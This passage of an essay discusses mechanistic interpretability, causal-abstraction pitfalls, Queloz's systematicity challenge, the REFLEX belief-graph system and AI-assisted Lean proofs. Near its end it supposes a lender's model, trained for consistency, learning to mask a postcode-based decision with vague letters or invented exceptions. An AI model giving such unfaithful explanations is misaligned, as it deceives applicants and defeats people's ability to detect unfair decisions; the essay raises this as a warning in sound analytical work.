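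- at about 12%, it had learned only that the answer is a number;
- at about 56%, it usually gave the number from one of the first two lines, which was often right because long chains tended to start there;
- above 99%, it could follow a chain from variable to variable.

Wu and colleagues traced the final method by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying the resulting activity into the original run, one place at a time. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program, as it had in the second stage. In most other programs, it moved along the chain of variables. Training had built the general method on top of the earlier shortcut, which the network still used.

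They also found that different parts of the network's activity represented numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part changed the network's answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. But they could not trace the number all the way through chains of four steps, so the account is incomplete even for this small network.

### The right answer by another route

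He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied questions that combine two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, a model can answer "When was Barack's wife born?" by first finding Michelle. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts of this kind and left 2,000 of them out of most or all of the combined questions. They then decoded the activity in the middle layers to see whether the connecting person, such as Michelle, appeared there.

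The connecting person did appear in some networks. Other networks, trained on a different selection of combined questions, became accurate on the held-back combinations without the connecting person appearing. He and colleagues call these networks "fake grokked", after "grokking", a network's sudden success on new cases long after it has learned its training examples.

The difference mattered when the networks had to learn 2,000 new facts. Suppose one new fact is that Ana's boss is Michelle. A network of the first kind could often combine this with the old fact of when Michelle was born to work out when Ana's boss was born. The fake grokked networks memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Knowing something about the mechanism therefore helped to predict a failure that didn't show up in the earlier scores.

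But a network using the intended mechanism could still fail. If the new fact was that Michelle plays tennis, the network could find Michelle when asked what sport Barack's wife plays and still not answer correctly. An analyst who had seen it find Michelle and then her year of birth might have expected it to handle her sport as well. He and colleagues decoded "Michelle" from a layer, which is weaker evidence than a patch would provide because it doesn't prove that later layers use that information. Their networks also had an unusual design that applies the same weights repeatedly, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

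### Does combining the parts destroy them?

The computer scientist Walid Saba thinks that research of this kind cannot succeed. In Communications of the ACM, he describes explanation as "inference in reverse", working back from a conclusion to the parts that produced it. His argument has three premises.

1. There is no explanation without semantics, meaning that the parts of a computation must stand for something.
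2. There is no semantics unless one can recover the parts from the whole.
3. Neural networks combine their parts irreversibly.

Saba concludes that no one can explain a neural network's output. To support his third premise, he imagines a neuron with two inputs and an output of 0.87. The output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, and infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87. In a symbolic system, he argues, one can always recover the parts, because the system keeps a record of how it combined them. He repeats the point in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that the original parts are lost once a network has "crushed" its inputs into tiny features.

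The neuron example is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Saba's later article uses the expression 3 × (5 + 2), which can't be recovered from the answer 21 either, since 20 + 1 and 7 × 3 give the same result. You can recover the parts from a symbolic program's *record* of its steps. Anyone who runs a network can also record every input and weight, and that record shows exactly how the neuron's 0.87 was produced. The two records differ in that only the symbolic program's has labels, such as "add".

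Patching experiments are a way of finding the missing labels. Wu and colleagues used patching to change the number in a line of a program without changing the variable's name, and Yang and colleagues used it to change a word's role without changing the word. Neither change would have been possible if combining the parts had destroyed them. Smolensky had already used tensor products to show in theory that the parts of a combined vector can be recovered, and these networks learned to keep parts separable without being designed to.

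The second premise is also doubtful. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 represents something and helps explain why the model answers 158, without anyone having to recover 226 and 68 from its activity. Saba also describes a trained network as a "fuzzy" lookup table that always fails on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from its training examples. Li and Webb's networks with large vocabularies are a counterexample, because they solved puzzles in which every word had swapped its usual role.

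A weaker version of Saba's claim still holds. A network's parts need not match human concepts, and some neurons that matter for arithmetic follow no pattern anyone has recognised.

### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

The opposite danger is that analysts will find whatever mechanism they look for. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, they need a translation that specifies which pattern of network activity corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. They can then swap a variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. If it does, the algorithm is called a *causal abstraction* of the network.

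In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, this test is uninformative if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, because a translation then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has a pattern that can produce it.

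If every input leaves its own pattern of activity in the network, a complicated enough translation can identify the exact input from that pattern. The translation can then work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose a pattern that makes the network give that answer, whatever method the network itself uses.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their task used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with up to 410 million parameters, even when the models' weights were still random and they couldn't do the task.

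The translation behind the false match did badly when Sutter and colleagues fitted it on one set of names and tested it on others. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited data that also works on new cases.

Restricting the translation helps too. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which can rotate the activity but not bend it, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear translations can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable an analyst is looking for. With somewhat more flexible translations, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

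Researchers disagree about how often such errors occur. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that one technical definition of an "illusion" would also rule out good explanations, and attributes the illusions reported in practice to how the method's critics trained and tested it.

The theorem casts little doubt on most of the findings above. Nikankin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues copied activity directly from one run to another, so no flexible translation could have produced their results. Li and Webb added and subtracted average patterns and then tested them on new words. The study of variable names and numbers did have to find the relevant parts of the activity, but it used simple linear methods. Analysts can still describe a real effect wrongly, which is a mistake the theorem doesn't address.

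### What an explanation of a patchwork can promise

If an analyst had shown that a network adds by carrying and handles every column of digits in the same way, people could expect it to add numbers much longer than any the analyst had tested, apart from slips and limits on length. The heuristics in Llama3-8B don't support that expectation. Nikankin and colleagues mapped them using whole numbers up to 1,000, which the model reads as single units. It reads larger numbers in pieces, and knowing that a neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help predict what the model will do with 61,226 − 4,068.

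Within the range the analyst has mapped, the explanation is much more useful. It identifies which neurons support an answer, and it correctly predicted that switching them off would reduce accuracy more on some problems than on others. If the account is right, many wrong answers should resemble the correct one, for example by having the right last digit or roughly the right size. But accuracy may vary between problems in ways that no short description captures, because each heuristic fails in its own set of cases. A full list of the heuristics and their failures would be more reliable but far too long for most people to use.

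An orderly mechanism justifies broader predictions only if the network uses it on the new input. The network that followed chains of variables still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line. If the first line of a program suggested a wrong answer, someone relying on the description "it follows the chain" might mispredict the network's output, even though that description is true of most programs the researchers tested.

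An analyst can always patch the network on the new input and find out what produced the answer. This may help someone who wants to contest a decision or repair the model, but it comes too late for someone who has to decide beforehand whether to rely on the network.

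## The hard systematicity challenge: how far models meet it and what has been tried

An explanation is most useful in advance when people can count on a model's next answer to fit with its earlier ones. Queloz's hard systematicity challenge is to build neural networks that justify this confidence. Such a network has to work towards a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and parsimoniously principled, which takes more than recombining "John", "loves" and "Mary" into new sentences.

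Queloz wrote in 2025 that language models had yet to meet the challenge, but part of his evidence is out of date. He quotes the philosopher Cameron Buckner's 2023 complaint that models of the GPT-3 generation tend to "meander incoherently in longer conversations", and adds that newer models are much more systematic. The tests he cites on long texts and memory date from between 2021 and early 2025, so they describe models several generations old. He also objects that a model may sound like a learned person in one conversation and contradict itself in the next. He compares language models to newspapers, which the satirist Karl Kraus described as indifferent to whether today's text contradicts yesterday's.

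### Why training rewards order within one answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, written by people who disagree with one another. The model has to continue a flat-Earth forum with claims that the Earth is flat and an astronomy textbook with claims that it is round. It scores well by fitting each text, whether or not the result is consistent with what it would write elsewhere.

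Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples, each pairing a request with a good response. The people who choose them presumably leave out responses that contradict themselves or need a new principle for every paragraph. Later, people rate the model's responses, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model towards responses that the second network scores highly. Raters tend to dislike muddled answers. Both stages therefore favour order, as Queloz points out, but mostly within a single response. Someone who rates an answer about returning headphones can't see what the model told another customer yesterday, so the rating doesn't penalise a contradiction between the two answers.

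Models could still become consistent across conversations, because the training goal rewards accurate prediction without specifying how the network should achieve it. Queloz notes that a consistent continuation of a text is more likely to be the actual one, so a network could get better at predicting words by becoming sensitive to consistency. It might keep one stable representation of the planet and another of what various writers believe about it, and use both to predict forum posts and textbooks. Only tests of the trained models can show whether any of them do this.

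### Consistency about facts and about policies

Arcuschin and colleagues found that the best models almost never contradicted themselves when comparing two things in both orders. Models did much worse on Mittal's test. All four sometimes broke their own stated rules about what they would refuse, and most did so often. Rewording the requests made a large difference.

The two tests used different models and methods, but the difference in subject matter could plausibly explain the gap. A model that knows whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro will give matching answers even if it has no general tendency to avoid contradictions. No outside fact determines what a model will refuse, so any consistency in its refusals has to come from the model itself. Tests on factual questions therefore probably overstate models' general tendency to avoid contradictions.

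A simpler check is whether a model accepts both a statement and its negation, which nobody should do. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) applied this check to Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, by asking it whether statements and their negations were true and counting each "yes" as a belief. The paper also describes a system built later to repair conflicts among the model's beliefs, in which the rule against accepting both a statement and its negation contributed more than any other rule. Entailer is far weaker than current models, so this result, too, is of historical interest.

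### Consequences that a model does not draw

A model can avoid saying "yes" to both a statement and its negation and still reject what its other answers imply. Entailer accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting produces a puddle, and that these two claims together imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But when Kassner and colleagues asked whether heating ice will leave a puddle, it answered "no".

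They measured how often this happened with the formula

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{rules whose premises the model accepts but whose conclusion it rejects}}{\text{rules whose premises the model accepts}}$$

Entailer's consistency score was between 85.7% and 88.2% on three sets of multiple-choice questions, so it rejected roughly one in eight of the conclusions that followed from its own beliefs by rules in its own belief network. The score also measures part of what Queloz means by comprehensiveness, because the model already had the beliefs and rules it needed to reach the conclusions it rejected.

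No one can draw every consequence of their beliefs, because there are infinitely many. A test has to select some, and Kassner and colleagues used those the model generated when prompted for reasons behind each possible answer. This method misses any connection the model doesn't generate. For example, their system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung, because the model hadn't generated the fact that people can live with one.

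Gaps can also arise when a network learns something new. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" sentences often fail to learn that B is A. Similarly, the "fake grokked" networks of He and colleagues memorised new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. So even if we know that a network has learned a fact, we can't assume it will use that fact wherever it applies.

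### Conflicts that need an explanation

Two true statements can seem to conflict. Suppose Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Rejecting one of these statements would restore consistency, but she may be buying it for her colleagues. Finding such a link removes the apparent conflict and also adds coherence.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tested whether 13 models could generate explanations that reconcile contradictory statements. They used 195 pairs of statements that a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, considered contradictory. An explanation counted as successful if it did not contradict the first statement and, together with it, made the second likely. The same model judged both conditions.

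| Model | Fits the first statement (%) | Makes the second likely (%) | Does both (%) | Does both, without written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 72.8 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.5 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.2 | 70.3 | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 62.1 |

The first three columns of results are for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning raised the success rate of all 13 models, but eight of them contradicted the first statement slightly more often. Success rates tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer.

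GPT-5.6 Sol made the second statement likely in 79.5% of cases but met both conditions in only 62.6%. In the 17% that make up the difference (33 of the 195 pairs), it accounted for the second statement at the expense of the first. One such explanation would be that Cassie used to hate coffee and now loves it.

The judge is fairly reliable on clear cases. Where at least 80 of 100 people had agreed about how two statements were related, its answer matched theirs 94.5% of the time. But people often disagreed about the pairs in this test, so its verdicts on those pairs deserve less confidence.

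A high score would also be ambiguous. The online shop's assistant could reconcile its statements about headphones by inventing an exception for each customer, which is Queloz's "I have others" problem. Explanations score well on the test if they would remove the conflict were they true, and nobody can check whether Cassie really buys coffee for her colleagues. Striving for coherence is useful only if the model can tell when a conflict has a real explanation and when one of its statements is wrong.

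### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Principled and parsimonious thought derives many particular claims from a few general ones. The standard example in science is the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler described the paths of the planets very accurately as ellipses. Newton found a law from which those paths follow, together with much else:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them, and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter, whichever bodies are involved.

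Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would take the same step. They used Newton's laws to simulate random solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer trained on these records accurately predicted where planets would go next, even in solar systems it had never seen.

They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and the result was nothing like Newton's law. When they repeated this with different samples of solar systems, they got different formulas, none of which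 made physical sense.

Part of the task was arguably impossible, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions alone don't reveal how strong the force on it is. That can't explain all of the network's errors, because its predictions were also poor along a single orbit, where the mass is constant and the force should depend only on the distance to the sun.

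Vafa and colleagues also developed a general test that doesn't depend on physics. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A researcher labels every possible board 0 or 1 at random, trains a network on a few labelled games, and has it label others. If the network's knowledge is organised around boards, it will give the same label to two games that end with the same board. It should also be able to give different labels to games that end with different boards, since a network that labels everything 1 would also pass the first check. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings.

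Networks trained on Othello did poorly on this test. They tended to group games by their legal next moves, which were all they had needed for their original task. Networks that did better on the test also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the board.

These were specialised networks, and a current language model can state Newton's law and calculate with it. The experiments are still evidence against a hopeful reading of Queloz's point about training, because a network can predict accurately without finding the most economical principle behind its data. The experiments also show how an explanation can mislead. "It predicts planets' positions as Newton's law would" is a good summary of the orbit network's original behaviour, but anyone who used it to guess the network's answers about forces would be wrong.

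Fascendini and colleagues found a comparable weakness in language models. They collected 30 riddles, including one about a cowboy who arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. (Friday is his horse.) They then changed each riddle slightly to remove the trick. In the new version of the cowboy riddle, he leaves on Monday, so Friday can simply be the day he arrived.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times with a one-sentence explanation. They got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, whereas 100 human participants got 50.5% and 80.5% right. In about half of their answers to the altered questions, the models treated them as trick questions, although Gemini 3.1 Pro usually interpreted them literally. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version.

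It would be sensible to look for a trick when a question makes no sense without one, but the models behaved more as if they looked for one whenever a question sounded like a riddle. None of them used extended reasoning, however, and writing out the steps might well have helped, as it did in tests of recombination.

### A belief graph, solved by hand

Kassner and colleagues counted Entailer's conflicts and also built a system, REFLEX, that repairs them. REFLEX adds a second program on top of the language model and leaves the model unchanged.

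1. It turns each possible answer to a question into a statement.
2. It asks the language model for reasons that would make each statement true, then for reasons behind those reasons, and so on to a fixed depth.
3. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the reasons really imply the conclusion, and records how confident the model is.
4. It adds the negation of each statement, along with rules that only one of the two can be true and that only one answer is correct.
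5. A solver looks for the cheapest way to make everything fit.

The result is a *belief graph*, a network of statements and the rules that connect them. To overturn one of the model's beliefs, the solver pays a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. To break a rule, it pays the weight of that rule. The solver minimises

$$\text{total cost} = \text{confidence in the overturned beliefs} + \text{weight of the broken rules}$$

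Real graphs have more than 350 nodes on average, but a small one is enough to show the method. Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. Entailer labeled both claims true, with higher confidence in the one about spiders. The calculation below uses invented numbers, and it omits the negations for brevity.

| | Statement | The model's belief | Confidence |
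|---|---|---|---|
| A | Giraffes give live birth | True | 0.70 |
| B | Spiders give live birth | True | 0.80 |
| C | Mammals give live birth | True | 0.90 |
| D | A giraffe is a mammal | True | 0.95 |

Three rules connect them:

- If C and D are true, then A is true (weight 0.90).
- A and B are not both true (weight 1.00).
- At least one of A and B is true (unbreakable).

Each statement can be true or false, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The unbreakable rule excludes the four in which A and B are both false. Rejecting C or D makes sense only if the solver also rejects A, because otherwise the rejection doesn't avoid breaking a rule. That leaves five options worth comparing.

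| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep all four beliefs and accept two answers | 1.00 |
| Reject B | 0.80 |
| Reject A and break the rule about mammals | 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60 |
| Reject A and C | 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60 |
| Reject A and D | 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65 |

The smallest revision is to reject the claim about spiders. REFLEX would answer "giraffes" and explain that a giraffe is a mammal and mammals give live birth. The model's confidence alone would have favoured spiders, but rejecting the claim about giraffes would have conflicted with its other beliefs.

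If the model had never generated the rule about mammals, the penalty for rejecting A would be only 0.70, which is less than 0.80, so REFLEX would answer "spiders". Its beliefs would be just as consistent as before, but its answer would be wrong. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the failures to missing rules and another 30% to false beliefs that the solver didn't correct. A rule can also be too general. Combined with the belief that a platypus is a mammal, the rule about mammals would imply that platypuses give live birth, but they lay eggs.

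The solver's choice can also be close. Kassner and colleagues interpret the costs as probabilities by giving each combination a weight of $e^{-\text{cost}}$. In the example with the mammal rule, the winning combination has a probability of about 20%, compared with 16% for keeping all four beliefs. The finished explanation doesn't show how narrow the margin was.

Here is what the method achieved on the three sets of questions.

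| Question set | Consistency, model alone (%) | Consistency, REFLEX (%) | Accuracy, model alone (%) | Accuracy, REFLEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX removed between two thirds and three quarters of the violations. This is not very surprising, since the solver is designed to reduce them. On practice questions, consistency fell to 90.4% without the rules about negation, to 93.8% without the rules linking reasons to conclusions, and to 95.8% without the rule that only one answer is correct.

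Accuracy hardly changed, so the corrections seem to have worsened about as many answers as they improved. Philosophers who raise the isolation objection would expect this, because the solver's only information about spiders or ice is the model's own beliefs.

REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question, so related questions can still get conflicting answers. The language model learns nothing from the corrections. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions and using its corrections to update the model. A system that did both would come much closer to what Queloz asks for.

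### Training for consistency and looking things up

Developers can also fine-tune a model for consistency directly, for instance by rewarding it when its answers to several versions of a question agree. This addresses the weakness of ordinary training, which scores one response at a time. But the reward would also have to include accuracy, because otherwise the model could be rewarded for repeating the same mistake.

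Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to reconcile apparent contradictions. The models became more accurate on two tests of reasoning about stories when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. This training may therefore have some benefits beyond the task itself, though Chan and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. If the shop's assistant looks up the printed returns policy every time, two customers who ask about headphones will probably get the same answer. Queloz describes retrieval as a way for models to mirror the order in the facts. Unlike a belief graph, it can bring in information the model lacks. But the assistant can still contradict itself about anything the policy leaves out, and if the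 shop has two conflicting versions of the policy on file, the assistant's answers may conflict too.

Queloz suggests that models might also learn to use the connections between truths to fix inconsistencies and gaps in their training data, at least in areas where the truth is systematic. In geography, the location of one city limits where its neighbours can be, so an error about one city's location will clash with many other facts. It is much less clear that moral truths constrain one another in this way, so a model that forced its moral views into a neat system might make them worse.

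Other methods have a model check its draft for contradictions or outline its answer before writing. Both can improve a long answer, but neither helps with contradictions between conversations unless the model can see what it wrote in the earlier one.

### Forty-three million lines that fit together

The largest consistent bodies of statements that AI systems have produced are in mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

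About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote it in 24 days in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and what comes before. The finished version has about 43.1 million lines.

This body of statements does extremely well on most of Queloz's dimensions. Each result rests on earlier ones and ultimately on a few axioms. The theorem states that the list of simple groups is comprehensive, and the hard part is proving that none is missing. The work also served what Queloz calls the critical function of systematising. It exposed many small mistakes in the published articles and 34 more serious departures that needed resolving, and it produced a new result in group theory.

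Parsimony is harder to judge. The Lean version has almost 2,900 lines for every page of the original, but line count measures how detailed a proof is, not how many principles it relies on.

Whether such projects meet the hard systematicity challenge depends on how much of the order comes from the networks. Axiom's staff supplied some of it. In an earlier project, Claude agents produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with much less human help. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote and proved the other statements, and checked the ones other agents had written.

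Much of the organisation still came from outside the agents. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform tracked the dependencies among 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

Anthropic later repeated the project without Prove2Me. The Russian technology site iXBT describes this run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One lead agent directed 999 helpers. Within ten minutes, it set up five database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and notes, and recording finished work. After 27 minutes the team had proved only three statements, so the lead agent postponed 47 difficult statements and moved nearly all the helpers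 to the remaining ten. For the hardest part, the helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep.

The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was seven times shorter than the first. But the agents had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate results to aim for, 47 smaller results from the first run, and the definitions they needed. The new coordination system is better evidence of progress than the apparent gain in parsimony, because the agents created for themselves much of the order that people had previously built into a platform.

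All of these projects relied on Lean to reject mistakes. Queloz's definition of striving allows for this, since a system may correct itself in response to outside feedback. Within mathematics, the agents and Lean together plausibly meet the challenge for consistency. But the definition also requires a robust disposition. Lean catches every invalid step in a proof, so success with it is weak evidence of how the same network would behave where no program can check its work as thoroughly, such as on a refund policy or a set of loan decisions.

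Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but someone still has to make sure that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. This becomes harder in a library with thousands of connected parts. Axiom's agents have also formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, in about 16 million lines. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes the company's chief executive, Carina Hong, on the need for definitions "to not fight with each other".

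People may also accept a checked proof without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and were satisfied that it did. But they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

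### Whether consistency makes explanations more faithful

REFLEX is the clearest case of a more orderly system giving more faithful explanations. Its answer depends on the repaired belief graph, so the relevant part of the graph shows the considerations that decided the answer. Kassner and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the system as a whole and make no claims about how the language model reasons internally. The graph shows why REFLEX rejected the statement about spiders, but not why the model was so confident about spiders.

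The improvement therefore comes from how REFLEX uses its explanations. If a language model wrote equally consistent reasons after it had chosen its answer, those reasons might not have influenced the answer.

Consistency makes a model easier to predict because it removes the randomness that limits even the best predictor, but it doesn't make the model's explanations more accurate.

Training for consistency could even make false explanations harder to detect. Suppose the lender's model decides by postcode but gives low income as its reason. An applicant can expose this by finding someone who earned less and got a loan. If the lender now trains the model to avoid such conflicts, the model could learn to do several things:

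- It could start deciding by income, which would make its letters true.
- It could write vaguer letters, such as "your application did not meet our criteria".
- It could invent a reason for every exception, such as the other applicant's steady job.

All of these remove the contradiction, but only changing how the model decides makes the original explanation faithful. With vague letters or invented exceptions, the model still bases its decisions on the postcode, but the contradiction that revealed this is gone.

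## How much systematicity to ask for, and where

Making a model more consistent can hide a false explanation, so more systematicity is not always better. Queloz doesn't think every AI system should be as systematic as possible. He asks which model needs to serve which function of systematising, and for which people, rather than simply whether AI should be systematic.

How much systematicity to ask of a model depends mostly on its function, which may be having a stable view at all, understanding an answer, deciding whether to believe it, criticising it or learning from it. Real cases fall somewhere between no model having to serve any of these functions for anyone, which would require no systematicity, and every model having to serve all five for everyone who might ever use it, which would require an enormous amount. The more varied the audience, the less shared knowledge an explanation can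 build on.

### Four systems

Queloz mentions a breast cancer detector, a recidivism predictor and a trigonometry tutor only to illustrate how different AI systems' roles can be, and he briefly discusses companion chatbots. Applying his question to all four gives roughly these answers.

| System | Main user | What the user needs to do | Dimensions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer detector | Radiologist | Decide whether to believe a result | Consistency, and coherence with other findings |
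| Recidivism predictor | Defendant or judge | Check that the treatment is fair | Principledness, and consistency across cases |
| Mathematics tutor | Pupil | Understand and remember | Coherence and parsimony |
| Companion chatbot | Someone who wants company | Relate to it as one character | Consistency |

**The detector** gives a score and perhaps marks an area on the X-ray. Moving the image slightly shouldn't change the score, and the radiologist has to compare the result with the ultrasound and the biopsy. A marked area she can examine herself and the detector's error rates for similar patients would be enough for her, without a general theory of what tumours look like. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that developers can test such a system for safety. A scientist using the same detector to discover which tissue patterns precede cancer would need much more, including a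 few general principles that cover many cases.

**The recidivism predictor** estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a judge may use the estimate when deciding on bail. The defendant needs to know the rule, how it applied to her, and whether it applied to others in the same way. She also needs evidence that the system used that rule. A short scoring rule, published in advance, would meet all of these needs, but it might still be a bad rule. For example, it might add points for being 19 because young people reoffend more often, and she could reasonably ask whether her age is a reason to keep her in jail.

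An AI tutor can teach three trigonometric identities as separate facts, or derive two of them from the third. Dividing sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 by cos²θ gives tan²θ + 1 = 1/cos²θ, and dividing it by sin²θ gives the other. The derivation gives the pupil less to remember and shows how the facts connect. It doesn't have to describe how the tutor's own network works, just as a lesson on carrying the 1 doesn't have to match the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. But if the tutor also grades exams, pupils need to know that it applied the same standard to everyone.

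**The companion** needs a stable character. If it says one day that it loves jazz and the next that it has always hated it, it spoils the impression of a mind with its own perspective, which Queloz thinks is part of what users want. It needs hardly any principles, and a companion that derived everything from first principles would be tedious. A remark such as "I like it because it's unpredictable" is enough explanation, provided that the companion doesn't later contradict it. The impression can also mislead people, since a consistent character is no evidence that the companion has a mind.

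General-purpose chatbots complicate this scheme because, as *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes, one chatbot can be a partner, a therapist and an adviser. Someone might chat with it about jazz and then ask whether to stop taking a medicine. The model and the user are the same, but the user now has to decide whether to believe the answer. Developers can't settle in advance how systematic such a model needs to be, so they have to prepare it for the most demanding uses it is likely to have.

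### The web of truth

Systematic explanations make the most sense when the subject is systematic. In a 2024 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "relatively simple web of truth" in which true things connect and lies don't. He gave this as a reason to expect language models to overcome gaps and mistakes in their training data. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, asks which subjects have this structure.

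He borrows an example from Rescher. Someone has drawn one x on a noughts-and-crosses board, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Seven statements are true of the board:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the top row.
3. It is not in the bottom row.
4. It is not in the middle column.
5. It is not in the right-hand column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

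Suppose statement 5 is missing from a model's training data. Statements 2 and 3 put the x in the middle row, and statement 7 rules out the right-hand square of that row, so the x can't be in the right-hand column. The model could therefore recover statement 5 by reasoning. It could recover any other statement except the first in a similar way, because knowing where one x is doesn't rule out a second.

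The connections can also expose mistakes. Suppose the data wrongly put the x in the bottom row. Statements 4 and 5 would then place it in the bottom left corner, but that square is on a diagonal, which contradicts statement 6.

Connections between beliefs can also spread mistakes. Queloz cites a principle from the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. For example, since Paris is west of Prague, it is also true that *either Paris is west of Prague or Keats did not die in Rome*. If a model comes to believe that Paris is not west of Prague but keeps the either-or statement, it has to conclude that Keats did not die in Rome, although he did. A sensible reasoner would drop the either-or statement, because the fact about Paris was its only support. But that requires keeping track of which beliefs depend on which.

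### When both sides of a conflict are true

Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams doubt that ethics forms a web of this kind. They think there are many distinct values, including honesty, kindness, liberty and equality. These values often conflict, and no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict.

Suppose Tom's friend asks what he thinks of her first novel, which is dull. He ought to tell her, because that would be honest. He also ought not to, because it would hurt her. Pluralists think both statements can be true. Tom has to judge which consideration matters more this time, but the other still applies, so he may regret hurting her or apologise for it even if he was right to be honest. If two statements about the location of Paris conflicted, however, at least one would be false, and the conflict would be a reason to trust both less.

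If this is correct, a model can't work out a missing moral truth from the others, as it can with a missing fact in geography, and finding a conflict doesn't show that it has made a mistake. Queloz concludes that ethics will be harder for models than geography. They might still learn a great deal from what people have written about particular moral questions.

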